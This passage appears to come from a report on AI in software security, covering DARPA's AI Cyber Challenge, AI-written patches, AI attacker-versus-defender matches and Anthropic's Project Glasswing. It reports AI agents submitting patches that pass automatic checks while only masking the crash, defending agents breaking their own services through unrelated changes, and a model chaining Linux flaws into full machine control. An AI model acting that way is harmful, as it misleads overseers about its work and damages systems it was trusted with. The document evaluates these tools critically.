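The scored part consisted of 48 challenges that the organisers built from 24 open-source projects, such as the network analyser Wireshark. They planted 63 flaws in the code, 40 in programs written in C and 23 in Java. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on past ones, so that a language model could not recall a published fix. In 16 challenges the systems had to search a whole program. In the other 32 they examined a recent change to a program, as a developer might before accepting new code. Eight of those changes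 contained no planted flaw, so a system could score on them only by finding a naturally occurring one.

| Submission | Points | What the system had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 | An input that makes the program crash or otherwise fail |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | A change that removes the flaw and preserves what the program does |
| Assessment | 0.5 to 1 | A verdict on whether another tool's warning is real |
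| Bundle | −7 to 7 | A grouping of the submissions that concern the same flaw |

An immediate submission earned full points, and a last-minute one earned half. The organisers then reduced a team's total on each challenge if too many of its submissions were wrong. A team that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. Both figures fit a formula in which a team keeps 1 − (1 − r)⁴ of its points, where r is the share of its submissions that were correct.

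This rule was lenient. The team Theori submitted 63 patches that counted towards its accuracy, and fewer than a third were correct. The penalty moved it from second place to third, but it still won $1.5 million. The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes to accept, would probably be less forgiving, because they have to spend time reviewing every wrong patch.

### How the winning system works

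Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the contest with a system named Atlantis. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's design.

**Mapping the code.** Atlantis first compiles several versions of the program, because its tools need different ones. It then locates the program's harnesses, which are small pieces of code that each feed an input to one part of the software, such as the part that opens PDF files. Starting from each harness, AI agents trace which functions call which others to find the code that an outsider's input can reach. They then search that code for possible flaws.

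**Generating test inputs.** Atlantis then uses fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. A fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs and changes them at random. When a changed input reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further, so the search gradually reaches deeper into the program. Many dangerous errors don't make a program crash, so the fuzzer runs a version with built-in checks, called sanitizers, that stop the program when, for example, it reads memory it shouldn't. For programs in C, Atlantis runs three fuzzers side by side and shares the useful inputs among them.

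**Reasoning with a language model.** Random changes rarely produce a valid compressed file or a correctly encoded web address, so a fuzzer may never get past code that requires one. A language model can read that code, work out the format and write a short script that generates suitable inputs. Other agents in Atlantis pick a suspicious place in the code, build an input that reaches it, and adjust the input until it triggers the flaw. Atlantis also passes their failed inputs to the fuzzers, since some may need only a small random change to trigger the flaw.

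Language models often report flaws that do not exist. Atlantis therefore reruns each input in a copy of the organisers' test environment and discards any that don't cause a failure. If the challenge concerns a recent change, Atlantis also checks that the same input doesn't make the older version of the program fail. It then removes duplicates by comparing stack traces, which list the functions running when each crash occurred. According to incomplete logs from the final, Atlantis generated 1,003 candidate inputs, of which 118 passed the contest's verification. A crash proves that a flaw exists, but an attacker usually has to do more work to exploit it.

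Atlantis has eight patching agents with different designs. They receive the program, the input that triggers the flaw and the crash report. Some first try to find the root cause, while others search the code and write a patch straight away. Atlantis stops when any agent produces a patch that passes its checks.

**Checking that the program still works.** Atlantis rebuilds the program with the patch, reruns the input that caused the crash, and runs the project's own tests. If any step fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again. Before submitting the patch, Atlantis also runs the patched program on the other crashing inputs it has found, in case the patch blocks only one way of reaching the flaw.

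The other finalists followed much the same sequence but relied on language models to different degrees. Trail of Bits used cheaper models for small, well-defined tasks inside a conventional program, whereas Theori let its agents direct most of the work.

### Results of the final

DARPA first announced that the systems had found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, and news outlets such as CyberScoop repeated these figures. Both percentages were based on a total of 70 planted flaws. The organisers later found that there had been only 63, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86% found and 68% patched.

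| All teams together | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The corrected page describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 that the teams found.

All these figures count a flaw if at least one of the seven systems dealt with it. AIxCC labelled the results "aggregate" in its slides at the award ceremony. No single system did as well. Kim and colleagues report that Atlantis, the winner, found 43 flaws, Theori's system found 34, and Trail of Bits' system found 28. The accuracy figures in Zhang and colleagues suggest that Atlantis submitted 31 correct patches. The team 42-b3yond-6ug found 41 flaws but lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission software.

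The systems did much better in the final than in the semifinal, but the two rounds are not directly comparable. In the semifinal, a team could score for a patch only if its own system had found an input that triggered the flaw. This requirement held back systems that were better at patching flaws than at finding them, and the final dropped it. The teams also had another year to work and newer language models.

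The systems searched 54 million lines of code and took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task and compares this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the slides show that $152 is the average cost of a success of any kind, including a crashing input or a verdict on a warning. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched, though much of that money paid for seven systems to search the same code. Atlantis alone cost $103,300 to run, or about $3,300 for each correct patch, which is more than 20 times the $152 figure but may still be cheap compared with expert labour.

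The real flaws are the best evidence that the systems could help outside the contest, because nobody had designed those flaws for it. DARPA counted 18 of them, six in C and 12 in Java. The systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws across ten projects and found that the systems had patched 12. The organisers reported the flaws to the maintainers through coordinated disclosure.

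### How hard the planted flaws were

A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that has survived years of use and review. To see how demanding the contest was, Zhang and colleagues tried standard tools on the same 63 flaws. Fuzzing without a language model found 34 of them, 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. Two simple patching agents, given the crashing inputs, correctly patched 31 and 33 flaws. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that only applied these techniques reliably could have finished in the top three.

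Many systems were unreliable. The Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space for its compiled files, which probably explains why two leading systems stopped scoring partway through. Another ran out of memory on its main machine and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to such failures, so the ranking is weak evidence of which methods are best at finding flaws.

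Language models did help find the harder flaws. Six of the systems each found between seven and 16 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed, for 22 different flaws in total. Of these, 15 were in challenges about a recent code change, where the change indicated roughly where the flaw was. Many of the others required an input in a complicated format. But no system found the flaws that could be reached only through several steps of encryption, where a model's small errors add up.

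This supports defenders using AI to check new code before release. There is weaker evidence that these systems could find most of the flaws in a large existing program.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A patch can stop a crash without removing the flaw. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. When a Ruby program passes 15 or more values to a function, mruby is supposed to pack them into a list, but it sometimes failed to because of a wrong number in one condition. Another part of mruby then treated a single value as a list and read memory it should not have.

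The human developers corrected the condition, while an AI agent instead added a check where the crash occurred. This stopped the reported crash, but a similar operation still triggered the flaw. The patched program also silently gave wrong answers on some inputs that didn't make it crash, and users may find wrong answers harder to notice than a crash.

Such errors were common in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Experts reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic check and rejected 38% of those from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 46% of those from a simple patching agent taken from Atlantis. The finalists did better. About 16% of the patches from Atlantis and about 21% of those from the Trail of Bits system were wrong, while all 11 patches that counted for the team Shellphish were correct. Shellphish's system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting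 the patch, which may have caught bad patches, but it also submitted far fewer patches than the leaders.

Newer models have improved. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the test with ten combinations of coding agent and model. The best correctly patched about 45 of the 63 flaws, or 71%, up from 33 with the 2025 version of Claude Code. Even so, between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. The team reviewed all 630 patches by hand and found 145 that passed the checks but were wrong. The most common fault was changing what the program normally does, which 55 of them did. Another 38 stopped the symptom without fixing the cause.

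*PatchBench*, from September 2026, is a harder test of newer models. Shen and colleagues chose 213 tasks in which the code that needs fixing is not among the functions listed in the crash report. For each task, they generated more inputs that trigger the same flaw, along with harmless inputs that should work as before. A patch had to handle both kinds correctly and pass the project's own tests.

| System | Stops the original crash | Stops related crashes as well | Preserves normal behaviour | Passes all checks |
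|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

Someone who checked only the original crash would think that the best agents had solved nearly every task. These results are worse than an average across all flaws would be, because of how the tasks were selected. *Prism* (2026) reports that its patching system fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the contest, or 84%. Of the 21 flaws where the crash report did not list the place to fix, it fixed 13, or 62%, which is close to the best result in *PatchBench*.

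Published flaws can also make AI look better than it is, because a model may have seen the developers' patch in training. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the agents' patches for an older set of public flaws closely resembled the developers'. They altered the code in *PatchBench* to prevent this. The contest's organisers had avoided the problem by writing new flaws, but that protection will weaken as the contest's data become public.

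Better checking could catch some of the errors. Team Atlanta had several agents patch the same flaw and asked another agent to choose the best patch. Three candidate patches were usually enough to match or beat the best single agent. More thorough tests would also help. *DeepDiff* (2026) points out that a project's existing tests may never run the code that a patch changes. Mathematical proof, which a later section covers, can rule out some kinds of error.

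In the worked model, wrong patches reduce the share of flaws a defender fixes in time. Suppose a company installs AI-written patches for every flaw it finds and relies on automatic checks alone. If a fifth of the patches are wrong, it can fix at most four fifths of the flaws in time, however quickly it installs the patches. The company may be even worse off than that, because it will stop looking for flaws it believes it has fixed.

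### AI attackers against AI defenders

The contest measured finding and patching flaws but involved no attackers. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes 23 matches between AI agents on Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical vulnerable computers. Each team had one agent to defend its own computer and another to attack its opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

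The agents made 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence. Defending agents patched at least one vulnerability in 54.3% of attempts, while attacking agents gained initial access (a first foothold on the other computer) in 28.3%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019).

The defenders' advantage disappeared under a more realistic definition of success. Defenders patched a vulnerability and kept all their services running in only 23.9% of attempts. Some had broken their own systems by changing settings unrelated to the vulnerability. When Balassone and colleagues also required defenders to keep the attacker out, the figure fell to 15.2%. Neither rate differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3% success rate.

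Balassone and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim that AI inherently favours attackers. It is weak evidence, because 46 attempts are too few to show that the two sides were equal. Under the strictest definition, the results are compatible with anything from a small advantage for defenders to a 30-point advantage for attackers. The starting positions were also unequal, since defenders had full administrative access to their computer and attackers had only the other computer's network address. Patching one vulnerability is also a different kind of task from breaking in, so comparing the two success rates doesn't show which is easier.

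The short matches probably made attacking harder, because attackers had to complete several steps in sequence. In practice, attackers can take weeks, but defenders may have to test a patch and install it on thousands of machines. People also sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the agents were not fully autonomous.

Two of the seven researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, the software that ran the agents. Balassone and colleagues conclude that defenders should urgently adopt such tools, and they recommend CAI. They reported the results that count against the defending agents, but no independent group has repeated the experiment yet, and Hack The Box has closed the part of the site that hosted it.

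The defenders often damaged what they were protecting, which is a reason to keep human review even when an AI system could install patches by itself.

### From the contest to real projects

DARPA released four of the seven finalists' systems on the day it announced the winners and said the others would follow within weeks. All seven are now open source. The contest's sponsors added $1.4 million for teams that could show they had used their technology in critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025).

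The systems were still hard to use after their code was released. Zhang and colleagues note that the teams had designed them for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge. A small open-source project may need something that runs cheaply on one machine. Researchers at Georgia Tech have since built OSS-CRS, an open platform meant to make such systems easier to run and combine, and Team Atlanta has written new versions of its patching tools for the platform.

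General-purpose coding agents now patch flaws better than the specialised systems that won the contest. In *PatchBench*, Buttercup and RoboDuck solved fewer tasks than Codex, even though all three ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Atlantis also solved fewer tasks than Codex, despite having up to four times the budget. The contest's systems still do things that a patching test does not measure, such as running fuzzers across a whole program and confirming each flaw.

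A project's maintainers also have to accept a patch before it protects anyone, and the contest did not test whether they would. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge AI-written patches. They asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to compare two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. AI had written every patch, but after each choice the researchers told participants that a human had written one of the two, then let them change their choice.

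Most participants ignored this information. Some switched to the patch labeled as human, and a few said they trusted AI less. Apart from correctness, people preferred patches that made clear how they removed the vulnerability, kept the program's existing functions and looked easy to install. Clear explanations should help maintainers review patches faster, but a language model can write a convincing explanation for a patch that is wrong. The experiment involved many students and only four vulnerabilities, so it is an imperfect guide to how experienced maintainers behave when AI tools send them hundreds of reports, as now happens to some of them.

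## Project Glasswing and early access for defenders

Some of the reports now reaching open-source maintainers come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it judged better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could fix important software before attackers had a similar tool.

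### The head start

Early on, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also found a flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn ordinary access into complete control of a machine. Maintainers had fixed all of these flaws by the time Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described them.

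Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Over 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have equally capable models within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimated that Chinese developers could reach that level by November 2026 or sooner. Glasswing is an attempt to use the time before then, known as the adaptation buffer, and it protects people only if defenders fix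 what they find before that time runs out.

Anthropic kept models of this class from the public for only about two months. On 9 June it announced Claude Fable 5, a version for general use, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported. But Anthropic's general models have safeguards that block most cybersecurity work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Vetted defenders therefore now have an advantage over the public mostly because they face fewer restrictions, rather than because they got the model first.

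### From scan to public notice

Each finding starts with a scan. Software around the model maps a project's code, starts several copies of the model to search different parts of it, and sorts what they find. For example, in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, Mythos Preview found a way to forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity, and wrote a working exploit. An attacker could have used it to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to customers.

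People at Anthropic or an outside security firm then triage the finding by reproducing the problem, reassessing its severity and looking for an existing fix. If the flaw is real and still unfixed, they privately send a detailed report to the project's maintainers. Anthropic calls a flaw "disclosed" at this point, although the public doesn't know about it yet. Coopersmith (2026) explains this meaning to readers of a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

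The maintainers take two weeks on average to write and release a patch for a serious flaw. Public notice comes last, usually as an advisory with a number in the CVE system, the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities. By convention, the finder waits to publish until 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. The delay gives users time to install the patch, a step the next section covers.

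Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of its findings in open-source software. Before it can reveal a flaw, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details that nobody can use to work them out. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that they haven't changed since. A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw was serious or even real.

### The figures from May

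Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, gave the first detailed results. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the two most serious grades.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
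| Found to be real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Found to be real and also high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |
| Described in a public advisory | 65 |

The 90.6% is a strong result for a tool that reads unfamiliar code, but it measures only whether a flaw exists. The model was much less reliable about severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September. Claude rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. An overworked maintainer needs to know which report to read first, so inflated ratings make correct findings less useful.

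Some maintainers had asked to receive every flaw without waiting for a human check, so the table is not a strict sequence. By then, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities, 1,129 of them unchecked. The 530 serious flaws include some of these unchecked flaws, whose severity is Claude's own estimate.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most of the reports were recent. Anthropic also probably misses some patches, because some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory and Anthropic then has to search for the patch itself. Finally, maintainers had more work than they could handle, and Glasswing was adding to it.

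The 271 fixes Mozilla made in a single Firefox release are more than three times the 75 serious flaws that maintainers had fixed across all the projects Anthropic scanned. Mozilla's paid staff could check each finding, fix the flaw and ship the result without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic's business customers were also quick, using a less capable, publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

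### Why the later counts disagree

In October, Anthropic announced that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 between April and October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 of these were of high or critical severity. Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher, because only some partners had answered its survey.

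A month later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) presented the project as close to a failure. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who also wrote the September analysis, reported that Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings and marked only 217 as fixed. He had separately counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, two of which attackers had exploited.

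| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 129,000 | Flaws that the surveyed partners said they had found and verified, in their own and other software |
| 5,500 | Verified flaws from Anthropic's open-source scans |
| 37,966 | Everything those open-source scans had flagged by 2 November, mostly unchecked |
| 217 | Open-source flaws that the public ledger marks as fixed |
| 442 | Published flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic |

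*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the 7,349 findings that had entered the ledger. Maintainers had fixed 217 and had received another 4,866 without visibly fixing them. Anthropic had yet to report 193 and had withdrawn 419, and the remaining 1,654 were duplicates. On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. Dividing the 217 fixes by 129,000 would be meaningless because the ledger leaves out the partners' own code, and dividing them by 37,966 would not show how maintainers respond to reports because most of those findings had never reached one.

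Even that is probably too low. In September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while its ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Garrity suspected nobody had reviewed the ledger properly. Garrity's count of 442 credited flaws is another sign that the ledger is incomplete, since projects usually publish a flaw once they have a fix for it.

The higher figure is still discouraging. Even if all 421 patches were for the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only about a quarter of them in more than three months. After that long, the newness of the reports no longer explains the shortfall. In the earlier worked model, a defender who fixes less than half of its finds in time never gains when both sides get better at finding flaws. Open-source projects may be in that position, while Mozilla and the large software companies probably are not.

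It is harder to tell how well the partners did. They found most of the flaws, but fewer than half of those in the survey revealed how many they had patched, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. There are indirect signs of progress, such as a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks that contained over five times as many patches as usual. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

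VulnCheck's figure of two exploited flaws out of 442 has at least two explanations. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, who choose targets they can reach and profit from. Or the fixes may have arrived in time, which is Glasswing's purpose. The figure also excludes the thousands of findings that remain private, because VulnCheck can only track published flaws. In the first half of 2026, by VulnCheck's count, attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, about the usual rate for all flaws.

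Both organisations have something to sell. Once their free credits run out, Glasswing participants pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) that Mythos Preview reads and $125 per million it writes, about five times the price of Anthropic's previous best model. Large totals of discovered flaws are good advertising for Mythos Preview. VulnCheck sells information about which vulnerabilities attackers actually use, a service that looks more valuable if most discoveries turn out not to matter. Anyone can check VulnCheck's arithmetic against the public ledger, but outsiders cannot check the partner survey.

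### The argument over withheld data

Bruce Schneier was more sceptical about Glasswing than about the Firefox results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discovery of so many flaws but noted that almost none had patches. He found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. He flatly denied that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models.

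Anthropic had already explained in the May report, two weeks before Schneier's post, why it was withholding details about the flaws. If it described a flaw before most users had installed the patch, attackers could use the description to target anyone still unpatched. It promised to give much more detail once patches were widely installed.

That is a good reason to hide the location of an unfixed flaw, but a weaker reason to withhold totals, such as how many flaws each group of partners found and fixed or what the searches cost, because these would help an attacker very little. The hashes will address part of Schneier's complaint, but only after Anthropic reveals the findings they represent, and by November it had entered less than a fifth of its findings in the ledger. The missing data also weakens Schneier's claim about other models, because outsiders cannot compare discoveries they have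 not seen.

### Independent tests of the model

Soon after the launch, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on the simulated company network described in the earlier section on attack and defence. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

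The network was an easy target because nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The testers had also given the model its initial access. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but they could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview at first failed a second simulation that modeled an industrial control system, but later completed it in three of ten attempts.

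In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find and assessed exploiting flaws separately from discovering them. For exploitation, it combined about 15 tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had considered the two models equal, partly because they were looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Glasswing partners received.

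Discovery was harder to judge, because the existing tests were too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 major organisations had published. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. A better model could explain this rise, but so could the extra funding for searches. Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI's Daybreak initiative added more. The company AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

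Epoch AI concluded that the gain in discovery might be mainly fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws matter. This gain is connected to the ability to exploit flaws, since a model that can exploit a flaw can also prove that it is real. Such gains matter most where people are the bottleneck, as in open-source software.

The finding also weakens the case that early access gives defenders a head start. If older and cheaper models can find many of the same flaws, attackers already had some of this ability, and withholding Mythos Preview mainly denied them help with turning flaws into exploits.

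### What maintainers received

Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, hoped that Glasswing would reduce maintainers' workload. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) argued that only organisations with large budgets had been able to afford advanced security tools, and that free access to a model that both finds and patches flaws could change this. He reported that the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, at first a sceptic, now called some AI-written patches "pretty good".

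Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with many poor AI-generated reports. By May, several had told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic then had to choose between overwhelming maintainers and leaving known flaws unreported.

Waiting is risky because if other researchers can find a flaw while it is in Anthropic's queue, an attacker can too. Between September and November, the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600. A duplicate is often a real flaw that somebody else has also found, so a high rate of duplicates is compatible with the 94.2% accuracy that Anthropic now claims, though Garrity doubts that figure. Garrity had also identified 18 findings that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them.

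Anthropic responded by launching OSS Scanner in October. People had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Projects that join the free service receive the model's reports without anyone at Anthropic checking them first. The reports include steps to reproduce each flaw and sometimes a proposed patch. Maintainers can tell the scanner which parts to test and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports. Unchecked findings have no 90-day deadline, according to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

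In a trial of an early version, professional testers examined 97 serious findings from 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which maintains widely used encryption software, called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling" but said that Anthropic's were as good as people's, and sometimes better. A report with a working exploit is especially useful because an engineer can confirm it immediately.

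The results were less encouraging for curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet. Its code is among the most heavily audited in the world. In the spring, Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in it. One was real but of low severity, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found problems better than earlier tools had. Even so, curl's maintainers remarked that there were few false positives, and with only five reports to read, the mistakes took up little of their time.

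By 6 November, Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic, and curl had published 34 of them. The project had rejected 19 of those 34 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. It had rejected about three quarters of the reports it had decided on, compared with one in 97 in Anthropic's trial.

Part of the difference may come from who judged the reports. A maintainer can reject a report because the program was never meant to be safe in the situation it describes, and Pogorelec notes that Anthropic warned that its reports can be wrong about a project's security assumptions. Curl is also an extreme case, because people and earlier AI tools had already found most of its flaws. One project can't establish how accurate the scanner is elsewhere, but this one shows that maintainers have to check the reports, and that this work may be greatest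 where the code is already in good condition.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This spares struggling projects a pile of unchecked reports but leaves them in the slower queue. Money for repairs could help them more. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers, with patching in widely used projects as one of three priorities. The credits pay for AI, but maintainers still have to find time to review what it writes, and the $4 million in donations at the launch is small by comparison.

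### Who gets access

The first partners were mostly large technology companies. IAPS noted that the group appeared to exclude the main makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, whose products run power grids and water plants. It was also unclear how much of the $100 million would reach open-source maintainers, who could hardly afford the model themselves.

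In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack on them could do, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect the most people quickly, since one fix in widely used software reaches all of its users, but it doesn't help with the unusual or home-made systems that a single hospital might run. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

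On 6 October Anthropic folded Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program, a broader scheme with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page sets out the rules.

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
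| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attempts to break into systems, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, now longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, such as power grids | The highest-risk tests | Up to 25 | None |

Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. All tiers ban uses such as extortion and the mass destruction of data. Most users must also let Anthropic keep records of what they do so it can look for misuse.

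Anthropic tested how well the tiers restrict the model by giving Claude Opus 5.5 a set of 50 multi-stage attack tasks. For users outside the program, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards.

The test shows that the lowest tier gives an attacker little help with this kind of task. The test didn't measure how often the safeguards obstruct legitimate defensive work, but Anthropic warns approved users to expect some of it to be blocked. For Red Team Access, safety depends mostly on Anthropic admitting the right people and noticing misuse. Applicants need background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of past security work. An attacker who stole an approved tester's account would get past all these checks.

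OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and restricted its Cyber model in April after criticising Anthropic for limiting Mythos, according to headlines collected by the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). Axios described the two companies as kingmakers, because security firms now compete partly on whether an AI company lets them use its best models. A firm that fails to qualify may lose customers to one that does, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The US government also helps review applications for Specialized Access. That could worry operators in other countries, some of whom had already lost access under the American order in June.

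Small organisations such as regional hospitals and local utilities can in principle apply to Defense Access, and Anthropic has started a separate programme that sends engineers as well as models to the people who protect industrial systems. But even the lowest tier of Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, and from 15 December 2026 it will require a form that resists phishing. Most businesses in the UK government survey mentioned earlier did not use any two-factor authentication, so many trailing-edge organisations would have to improve their security before they could apply.

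## PHP2Shell and the time it takes to install a fix

The patch gap is the time between a patch's release and its installation on the machines that need it. In October 2026 it became an urgent problem for much of the web. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, either flaw let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. This could let an attacker read a site's customer records, alter its pages or move on to other machines.

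### From suspicion to proof

PHP's developers had known about part of the problem since 2024. A security firm audited PHP that year, and a developer fixing one of its findings noticed that PHP could corrupt its own data if it ran out of memory at a bad moment. Nobody knew of a way to exploit this. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes to many add-ons that other people maintain. The security team made decisions by consensus, couldn't agree, and repeatedly stopped and restarted the work. The foundation, which pays developers to work on PHP, calls the delay a structural failure. The team is now moving towards majority decisions.

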